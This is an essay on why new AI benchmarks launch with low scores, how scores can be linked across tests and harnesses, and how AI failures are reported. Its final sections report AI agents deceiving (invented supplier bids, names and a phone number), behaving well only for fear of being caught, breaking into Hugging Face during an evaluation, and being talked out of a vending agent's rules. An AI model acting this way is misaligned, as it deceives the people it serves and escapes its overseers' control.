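| 36 hours | 80% | 10% |
| 216 hours | 96% | 40% |
| 1,296 hours | 99% | 80% |

Scores rise steadily in both columns. A reader would miss this progress only by looking just at the two launch scores, which are both 10%. In this example a reader can't infer h from the launch score alone, because the evaluator always picks tasks nine times as long as the horizon. The reader would also need to know the length of the tasks, and few benchmarks have good data on how long their tasks take humans.

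A 36-fold rise is just over five doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as The Information reported in November, the cycle takes about 19 months, which is close to how long several hard benchmarks have lasted. The match may be a coincidence, because the result depends heavily on the slope. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 had a slope of about 0.6. At that slope, the evaluator would need tasks about 39 times as long as the horizon to get a 10% launch score. The horizon would then have to grow about 390-fold before the score reached 80%, so the test would last longer, but its replacement would still start at 10%.

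### How evaluators filter out what models can do

In practice, few evaluators choose tasks by length alone, and many remove the tasks that models get right. Phan, Gatti and colleagues did this for the exam they introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions in over a hundred subjects and had to try each one on several leading models before submitting it. The organisers rejected questions the models could answer, and let a multiple-choice question through only if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

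The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which went on to human reviewers, and the final exam has 2,500. If every attempt had been a separate question, the models would have solved more than 80% of them. The true share is unknown, because contributors could change a question and try again. They were also trying to write questions the models would fail, with a $500,000 prize pool for the best ones. Even so, a benchmark of every question they tried would clearly have produced much higher scores than the published exam.

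On the published exam, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for OpenAI's o1, and o3-mini reached 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They explain that models still got some questions right because their answers vary between runs, and warn that small gains at scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

They also say that the scores show a significant gap between models and human experts. There surely was a gap, since the contributors knew answers that the models couldn't give. But a score of 3% or 8% doesn't measure its size, because the organisers had removed the questions on which models did as well as the experts. Models are also being compared with a thousand specialists, each answering in their own field, and no single person could do nearly as well across the whole exam.

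Removing the examples that models find easy produces harder tests as models improve. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined language understanding tests from which researchers had removed the examples a particular model found easy. Scores generally fell across models, and the tests were harder when the filtering model was stronger. An evaluator who filters with this year's best models will therefore get a harder test than one who used last year's, even if neither chose a difficulty level.

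Selection can also make models look better than they are. For *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, researchers kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. Because this could inflate those families' safety scores, they compared 15 models from the five families with three models from outside them. They found a large difference and attributed it to the strong Claude and GPT models in the first group. However, three outside models are too few to rule out an effect of the filter.

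*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding* already argued in 2021 that collecting examples on which models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It recommends that evaluators instead build tests that validly cover the skill, have consistent answer keys, include enough questions to detect real differences, and discourage harmful bias. Launch scores on such a test would be easier to interpret, but in 2026 the best models might score close to the maximum on release. Evaluators who need room for scores to rise would still have to look for something harder. Epoch AI says that new benchmarks must keep "finding places where models still struggle".

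Evaluators even advertise low scores. Artificial Analysis and IBM built a test in which models find the causes of computer-system failures, and the best model scored 47%. *ITBench-AA* describes it as one of the "least saturated" tests of agents in Artificial Analysis's collection because every leading model scored below 50%. The firm also removes tests that models have nearly solved. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, it replaced three at once, including a mathematics test on which GPT-5.2 scored about 97%, and moved towards harder business tasks. This makes sense for a firm that ranks models, but anyone who judges AI by its current tests will mostly see tasks that models haven't yet mastered.

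### The 3% headline

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test that produced a striking failure figure in June 2026. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, developed by experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey, in four simulated office projects that each last several weeks. Models have to produce work such as financial models and board presentations, using information spread across nearly 2,000 files, which include exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Graders mark each piece of work against a rubric of pass-or-fail checks and compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with another model's.

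Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate, but it passed every check on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* opened with the 3% figure and said even the best model "fails at realistic knowledge work". The article was accurate, and it also reported that the stronger models tend to meet the obvious requirements and miss details scattered across several sources.

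The article left out how many of the checks models passed. Artificial Analysis reports that its strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the task instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Fable 5 had the highest overall pass rate in this group, so its rates were probably higher. The article also mentioned that no model scored above 50% on 31 of the tasks, which means at least one model passed more than half of the checks on each of the other 60. By these results, models do a lot of the work but leave mistakes in nearly all of it.

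All-or-nothing scores like the 3% figure can also stay close to zero while a model improves a great deal on individual criteria. GDP.pdf, another test in the firm's collection, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 76% of them would score only 3%, and one that met 92% would score 34%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the best score in early September, at 33.2%. In practice, failures cluster in the hardest tasks, so Astra probably met fewer than 92% of the criteria.

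### What happened after the headline

Fable 5 kept its lead for about five weeks. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), published on 24 July, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 a score of 1,720 on AA-Briefcase, compared with 1,574 for Fable 5. These are Elo ratings, and on the usual scale a 146-point lead means winning about 70% of comparisons. Opus 5 gained mainly on the rubric and the quality of analysis, so models were improving on the checks behind the 3% figure.

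In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Fable 5.1 as effectively tied with Opus 5, but ahead of it on rubric correctness. On the later *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard, which includes models released in November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1,811 points and Opus 5 is fifteenth with 1,653. Opus 5 had led Fable 5, June's best model, by 146 points. Adding that to Sonnet 5.5's 158-point lead over Opus 5 suggests that Sonnet 5.5 would beat Fable 5 in about 85% of comparisons, though this estimate is rough because the test changed version in between.

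Opus 5's rating dropped from 1,720 in July to 1,685 in September and then to 1,653, although there is no reason to think the model got worse. An Elo rating measures a model against its rivals, and Opus 5's rivals had become stronger. The new version may also have shifted the scale.

Neither the July announcement nor the leaderboard gives a newer figure for the share of tasks that a model completes without a mistake. The leaderboard compares rubric pass rates by type of file, but only after rescaling them so that the best model always gets the top mark. The rankings clearly show that models have improved since June, but they can't be converted into that share. The published figure is still 3%, from a model that others soon overtook.

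### Do experts underestimate AI?

A selection effect in the published results doesn't prove that they have misled anyone. The best evidence on whether they have comes from forecasters, whose predictions researchers can check.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, economists, other experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

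The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A comment under the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, which makes this case less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while each of the previous four leaders had solved one. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%.

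An earlier tournament gives stronger evidence. In 2022 the institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters to predict AI's scores on three benchmarks and when AI would first achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI did better than most of them expected on all four questions. Domain experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, domain experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

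The institute didn't investigate whether reports of AI failures caused these errors, so that link is conjecture. The recent series of very hard real-world tests hadn't begun in 2022, so it can't explain the tournament results, although MMLU, one of the three benchmarks, had once been difficult for models. Forecasters may also have assumed that things change slowly, which is often a good assumption. Across all settled tournament questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

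People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
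| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition problems) | 62% | 82% |

These people presumably knew that AI fails many new tests, and their forecasts were still fairly accurate. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was even too high. But they had an easier task than the tournament's participants, because they forecast only a year ahead and the survey gave them the current scores.

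Forecasters' largest error on a benchmark, Cybench, may show that a test's reputation can mislead people. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations forecasters had given and guessed that some had underestimated Cybench scores because they thought about how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high hacking scores. This is only slight evidence, since it rests on one writer's reading of a small number of comments.

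The same forecasters predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue is not a measure chosen for being hard for AI companies, so people can evidently underestimate AI even when the tests aren't selected for difficulty.

### What the public believes

It is harder to say whether the general public has been misled, because surveys tend to ask how people feel about AI. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US adults, 54% described themselves as cautious about advances in AI, 47% as concerned and 38% as sceptical. A sceptical person may doubt that AI works well, or believe it works but distrust the companies behind it.

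Other surveys come closer to the question. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults what AI is and what effects they expect from it. *How do people think AI works* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed a survey of 2,301 US adults on that subject. But people can know what AI is or how it works without knowing how often it can complete a given job. Pew's Eileen Yam told the 80,000 Hours podcast that her team tries to keep its questions "at a broad attitudinal level" because many people don't know the technical terms.

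A pollster could describe a few ordinary tasks without technical terms, ask people how often they think the best AI would succeed, and compare the answers with test results. Even if people guessed too low, the poll wouldn't show why. To find out, researchers could give one group the 3% headline and another group the same result with the share of checks passed and the later rankings, then ask both to predict next year's score. Until someone does this experiment, the claim that failure reports mislead the public is plausible but untested.

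### Model launches give the opposite impression

People also hear a lot about AI's successes, especially when a company releases a model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's best computer use model" and listed tasks it could do, such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. Developers choose which benchmark scores to feature. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Anthropic often put SWE-bench first in its announcements.

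The same evaluator can report both failure and progress. Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic evaluate Opus 5 before its release, and in *Opus 5* (2026) it reported that the model had the highest scores so far on AA-Briefcase and on GDPval-AA, its own version of OpenAI's test of office work. Five weeks earlier, it had reported that the best model almost never completed an AA-Briefcase task perfectly. Much of the difference in tone is probably because the June report accompanied the launch of a test, while the July report accompanied the launch of a model.

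The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 scored 1,861 on GDPval-AA, "far above the human baseline of 1000". Taken literally, that rating means Opus 5 would beat the human baseline in more than 99% of comparisons. Differences between the tests help explain why this seems to conflict with the June article. GDPval's tasks come with the files a model needs, while AA-Briefcase hides some of the requirements among many files. A document with mistakes can also win a comparison if the other document looks worse.

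Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that new benchmark results excite journalists every few months, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of when AI will match superforecasters left out important details from the full report. The company benefits when people doubt AI forecasters, but the pattern it describes is familiar from model launches.

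Averaging evaluators' results with developers' wouldn't give an estimate of how often AI succeeds at ordinary work. Evaluators picked their tasks because models failed them, while developers picked which scores to report because their models did well.

### Are evaluators moving the goalposts?

Some people see the constant replacement of tests as moving the goalposts. They say sceptics present a test as proof of what AI can't do, then say it never meant much and produce a harder one when a model passes. The charge is fair against anyone who said that passing a test would prove something and later took it back, so checking it means finding out what people said before models passed.

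Humanity's Last Exam does well on this check, despite its name. When the best scores were still around 10%, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. They said a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but wouldn't by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own or had general intelligence. They also called the exam "far from the last benchmark for AI", so evaluators' current move to real work is consistent with what they wrote.

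GPQA is a harder case. High scores on it didn't bring the economic effects that some people had expected, so they concluded that it measured less than they had thought. Changing one's mind about a test when predictions based on it fail is reasonable, provided people admit that they expected more from it, although from outside it looks much like moving the goalposts.

Evaluators can also reply that a new test measures something the old one didn't. The first two versions of ARC-AGI consisted of fixed puzzles, which the best models now solve almost perfectly. The third consists of games in which a model has to cope with an unfamiliar and ambiguous situation, plan, and apply what it learned on one level to the next. A perfect score on the puzzles didn't show whether models could do this. ARC Prize argues in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that real-world tasks make the same demands.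 AA-Briefcase also provided new information, since Artificial Analysis found that even the strongest models did worse as the number of files they needed increased. An office that wants to give an AI agent its email archive has good reason to care about that failure, however well models do on other tests.

The reply is less convincing when a new test contains harder versions of the same tasks. Humanity's Last Exam, like the older MMLU, has academic questions with fixed answers in many subjects. Its launch scores mainly showed that contributors could still find questions the models got wrong, and the filter made low scores very likely. The exam became more informative when newer models began to answer questions that earlier ones had got wrong.

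Even when a new test measures something new, its failure rate can't be compared with the failure rate at the previous launch. Evaluators could make this obvious by publishing the same model's score on the old test next to its score on the new one. In the worked example, they would then report 80% on the 9-hour tasks and 10% on the 324-hour tasks at the second launch.

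## How can scores be compared when the tasks keep changing?

If a model has taken both an old test and its replacement, evaluators can use its two scores to estimate how much harder the new test is. They can then place models that took only one of the tests on the same scale. Exam boards do something similar with item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate students' ability and question difficulty together. Comparing models this way works best when both tests measure the same ability, which is doubtful when real work replaces exam questions. It can also go wrong when evaluators change a test's tasks or harness but keep its name.

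### Linking two tests

In the simplest version, a model's chance of success depends only on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives ability − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, so any score between 0% and 100% can be converted into a gap between the two.

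Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one. Since ln(0.9 / 0.1) is about 2.2, A is 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2.2 units below the new one's, so the tests are 4.4 units apart. Model B scores 50% on the new test, which puts it 2.2 units above A. Evaluators can predict that B would score about 99% on the old test without running it. Model C scores 90% on the new test, which puts it 2.2 units above B.

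| Model | Ability, relative to A | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| B | 2.2 | 98.8% | 50% |
| C | 4.4 | 99.9% | 90% |

The two steps are equally large, and each adds 40 points on the new test. On the old test, the first step adds about nine points and the second adds one. If 1% of the answers in the old test's key were wrong, the second gain would be very hard to see.

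The link is weak if the models that took both tests scored close to zero on the new one. If a model solves one task in 100, solving a second would lower the estimated difficulty by 0.7 units. If it solves 50, solving one more would lower it by only 0.04. Launch scores on new tests are usually very low, so links are least reliable when made on launch day.

Choosing tasks because models fail them makes this worse. Suppose evaluators kept tasks partly because A failed them, and A would have scored 20% on fresh tasks of the same kind. The true gap between the tests is then 3.6 units, and B leads A by only 1.4 units. Selecting tasks this way lowers launch scores and can also exaggerate the next model's progress. Evaluators can avoid this by linking the tests through models that played no part in choosing the tasks.

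### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach to combine dozens of benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index uses the formula above with a slope for each benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

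A benchmark's slope shows how quickly scores rise with ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the first version of ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

The ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Fithian points out that METR's time horizon ties ability to human working time, while the ECI gives up that real-world link so it can combine many kinds of benchmark.

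Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has the highest score, 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. By the formula, going from 169 to 174 would add only half a point on ARC-AGI and about four points on WeirdML, so the evidence that Fable 5.2 is better has to come mostly from harder benchmarks.

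Epoch AI found that the record score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, not far from the 3.6 months that The Information reported for METR's new tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the results used to calculate the index.

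The index still needs new tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so the best models would eventually drop out if nobody replaced saturated benchmarks. The newest benchmarks have few good scores so far, and Epoch AI thinks this makes them look somewhat harder than they are.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. It uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. *Messier* (2026) avoids this by fitting the simple formula to results on individual tasks, and its ranking closely tracked Epoch AI's for 74 models. This agreement supports the order of the models but doesn't test the size of the gaps between them.

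A model's score can also change after its release. Astra scored 166 in an early breakdown and 169 in November, probably because Epoch AI had added results and changed its statistical method. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method changed scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Even a change that small matters when two leading models are two points apart.

### One ability or several?

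The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Both figures assume that a single ability explains a model's scores on every benchmark.

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an early breakdown by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A software company that chose Astra because of the 99% figure might well have chosen the wrong model.

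For simplicity, Epoch AI assumes that a single number can describe a model, though it admits that no number can do so fully. The assumption works fairly well on the benchmarks in the index, and for those with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained about 81% of the variation on average. But the errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which relies on images. Greg Burnham's analysis found a second factor in the scores, which he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

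The assumption is even harder to defend when human scores are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post that adds human baselines, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Because no single order of difficulty can fit both people and AI, the post estimates four abilities for each test-taker.

Real work probably needs abilities that exams barely test, such as operating design software or finding a requirement in old emails. Suppose models A and D both score 90% on an old exam, but on a new set of office projects A scores 10% and D scores 30%. The tests are then 4.4 units apart based on A's scores but 3.0 based on D's. With few tasks, this difference could be due to chance. If many pairs of models show the same pattern, the tests measure different things and no single distance between them is correct.

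Scores on real work also depend on more than the model. Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index, for example, probably came from longer time limits and better tools. The ECI combines that benchmark and GDPval with old exams such as MMLU, so it summarizes general progress reasonably well but is a poor estimate of how well a model does a particular job. A separate index for real work, like the ones for mathematics and software engineering, would be more useful to employers. It would require testing many of the same models on several real-work benchmarks, which is hard because those benchmarks are expensive.

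Analysts can at least make explicit how they link old scores to new ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services adjusted for quality, links generations of models through "anchor" benchmarks. An anchor must have scores for both older and recent models and still separate the recent ones, and ten benchmarks qualify. The paper fits the anchors first and holds them fixed, so that a new benchmark with few results can't distort the scale, and then tests whether the anchors are reliable. This is more cautious than letting every benchmark influence the link, but the anchors can't account for an ability that none of them measures.

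### Same name, different test

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, isn't scored by pass rate, so its scores can't be compared directly with those on the first two versions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1. An agent that needs ten times as many moves as a person gets 1% on that level. An agent that finished every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline would score about 63%.

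A model's score also depends heavily on what the harness lets it remember between moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each move, and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the official harness, so which model appeared to be ahead depended on the settings used for Sol.

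François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if developers report them along with the cost. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, with good reason. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% in a game the harness was designed for and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

In September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. That run cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that used OpenAI's set-up. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and an EconoTimes article (2026) notes that the company highlighted the higher score. If these were pass rates, the same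 model's two scores would be 6.4 units apart on the scale above, nearly three times the distance between models A and B.

The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's role, because similar settings had raised the older Sol only to 38.3%. The higher score is useful evidence of what developers can get from Astra through OpenAI's service, but the Standard score is better for ranking models from different companies and leaves more room to measure improvement. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with an adapter, which means that set-up can no longer distinguish the two Astra models.

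Quiet edits to the tasks cause a similar problem. OSWorld tests whether a model can do 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI's review found that an update in July 2025 had changed most of the task instructions, and that the developers had changed about 10% more since. If a tenth of the tasks had been impossible until the developers fixed them, a model that solves 70% of sound tasks would score 63% before the fix and 70% after it, without improving.

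Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the model must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. The grader checks for particular elements in the page's code, so a redesign would make the task unsolvable. Scores can therefore fall as well as rise for reasons unrelated to the model.

A new version number solves only part of the problem, because readers can overlook it. The best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported the same score for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Anyone who missed the "2.0" would think progress had stopped. People took a median of two minutes on the original tasks, while Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the new ones.

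### Keeping a saturated test in use

When scores on a test bunch near the top, evaluators can keep the test and use it to measure something other than accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tries this with CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce a result from a published paper using the paper's code and data, without set-up instructions.

They first read the agents' logs and repaired the test. Among the 45 original tasks, they found 15 with errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Many of these faults were hard to notice until agents became good enough to run into them. The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. A second set has 19 tasks, mostly from fields that the original didn't cover, such as physics and engineering.

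Both sets were still saturated. The best agent scored 100% on v1.1, and five others each missed only one task. Two of the 12 agents tested on the second set also scored 100%, so the high scores weren't limited to the original fields. Even when evaluators keep a test, repairing it can mean that new scores aren't directly comparable with older ones, as happened with v1.1.

Agents with the same score still differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The harness made an even larger difference.

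| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Reasoning settings differed between some of these runs, so the table doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the harness. Still, CORE-Agent was the best harness for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4, so ranking models in any one harness could be badly misleading. Opus 4.5 got the same score in two harnesses, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one harness, but neither solved all 39 in any single harness.

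To measure reliability, the researchers reran five agents five times each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. The agents passed 93% of the time on average but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was about as useful as guessing for telling right answers from wrong ones, so a scientist using them would still have to check everything.

The last part of the study measured how much agents speed people up. Five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, 25 by hand and 25 with GPT-5.4. Papers were assigned at random, and each attempt was limited to three hours. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long, which is probably an underestimate because five manual attempts hit the limit and no assisted ones did. However, the participants had helped write the study and had no verified answers to check against, so the experiment shows that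 the assisted work was faster but not that it was equally correct.

Nadgir and colleagues present these measures as an alternative to replacing saturated tests. Their results on cost, harnesses and reliability support that view, because they came from the saturated test itself. The speed-up study used different papers, so it needed new tasks just as a replacement benchmark would. None of these measures restores an upper bound on what the models can do.

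### Four ways to preserve comparisons

The easiest option is to keep running old tasks on new models, because the tasks and graders already exist. This works while the new models still fail a fair number of the tasks, and it can extend a series of scores back to earlier models. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* suggested adding saturated benchmarks so that the index could cover models from before 2023, which it left out. Once the leading models are near the ceiling on the old tasks, running older models on the new tasks is much more informative, as A's 10% was in the example. Evaluators have to do this before developers withdraw the older models.

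A safer option is to let the old and new suites overlap, so that evaluators can measure how the new tasks affect scores. METR kept most of its tasks when it enlarged its suite in January 2026 and re-estimated older models' horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, although the model had not changed. The shared tasks have to be hard enough to separate current models, though, and they become more exposed to contamination the longer evaluators use them.

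Evaluators can also design tasks that can be made harder, as MirrorCode does by using larger programs. This keeps the kind of work the same, which makes it more plausible that the tasks measure one ability. But even the hardest version can become too easy. CORE-Bench originally had three levels, with the same questions but less information for agents at each, and agents have now saturated the hardest.

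Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows two other ways to raise difficulty. The firm now reports scores on a hard subset of CritPt v2, a physics test, and anyone with the full results can compute scores for both the subset and the whole test from the same runs. It is also adding harder tasks to its robotics test, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79. Unless the firm reports scores on the original tasks separately, later scores won't be comparable with that one.

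Finally, evaluators can decide in advance when to retire a test. ARC Prize set a threshold of 85% for its contest on ARC-AGI-2, and Faisal reports that the format ended after four teams passed it. A fixed threshold is easy to understand and makes it harder for anyone to retire a test because they dislike the results. But no single score suits every benchmark, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out. On SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tasks may have limited honest scores to about 84%, a threshold of 85% might never have been reached.

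A better rule for retiring tests would set a separate condition for each use. An evaluator could stop using a test to rank the leading models once repeated runs no longer separate the top five, and withdraw it if an audit finds more than a stated share of faulty tasks. The rule should also require a period in which evaluators run every new model on both the old test and its replacement, with the same harness and fixed versions of the tasks. This overlap costs little compared with building a new suite, and evaluators can't easily add it later.

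## Does publishing AI failures in detail inform people or mislead them?

A detailed report of an AI failure helps people who use the details, such as researchers who want to check the grading. Most other people hear a short retelling, which can mislead them because it often leaves out which model failed, how hard people tried to make it fail, and whether newer models still fail. The kind of failure also matters, because some failures are signs of considerable ability rather than weakness.

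### Inability and misconduct

In a capability failure, the model could not do the task, as when Luna lost track of its shop's staff schedule. In a conduct failure, the model did something it should not have done, whether or not it completed the task. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund and decided to keep the money.

AI misconduct can take a lot of skill. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, which a weaker system could hardly have done. Claude Opus 5's result in Andon Labs' vending simulation is a less alarming example. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182 after a simulated year. It also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to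 refunds. Readers need to know about both the balance and the misconduct, or they may think the model was bad at business or miss how it made the money.

Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that the model did much worse than Opus 4.7 in the simulation but behaved better than other recent Claude models. It also describes Opus 4.8 as "scared of getting caught". A model that behaves well to avoid detection may behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

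Sometimes a model fails because its developer limited it. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes users who believed that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. One had built a tool that sends such work to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when people use the model, but that it had limited some AI research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2. If that explains the failures, they resulted from a company decision that users could not have identified from the failures alone.

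### What transcripts can change

Published transcripts let other people check the grading. Nadgir and colleagues found wrong answers in CORE-Bench's answer key by reading agents' logs. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and a pass rate alone would not have revealed it.

Transcripts can also change how people interpret a success. Kapoor and colleagues' iPhone app trial counted as a success, but the logs, which the team released in full, showed that the agent had made up a phone number. Earlier in the same run, the agent had asked the team for login details. An agent that sometimes asks for help and sometimes invents an answer is hard to supervise, because people can't predict which it will do.

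A model's reasoning can help separate mistakes from lies, which Andon Labs says are hard to tell apart. One of its shop agents, running on a small OpenAI model, told Lukas Petersson that a pricing team set the shop's prices. When he asked who was on the team, the agent named four people. The messages alone look like an ordinary hallucination, but the published reasoning shows that the model knew it had no names to give and considered using placeholders before presenting invented names as real people.

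Details also help institutions prepare. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple before they published. Their report shows that an AI can publish an app, and it also includes details that a store operator trying to limit spam would want, such as the cost of a submission and the steps that still needed a person.

Few evaluators publish this much. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked at least one of a clear statement of the ability under test, a record of human help, public logs, and an account of cost alongside results. Andon Labs anonymised and sometimes shortened the excerpts in its safety report, so readers can't tell how typical they are. The company says that most of its agents' false statements are unintentional and that the agents usually correct them when challenged. It also saw no agent refuse to shut down or try to collect customers' sensitive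 information. The report covers these reassuring findings in a few sentences but spends a page on the $1 Cybertruck.

### How one failure travelled

The original account of the Wall Street Journal's office vending machine is detailed enough to show what retelling does to a failure. Joanna Stern of the Journal wrote it in December 2025, and To Vima republished it. She ran the machine for three weeks with Anthropic and Andon Labs. The first version of the AI agent, Claudius, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at first kept strictly to its rules. Then the Journal let nearly 70 journalists into the chat. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a free-for-all. Another claimed that Claudius had broken a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging. All prices dropped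 to zero.

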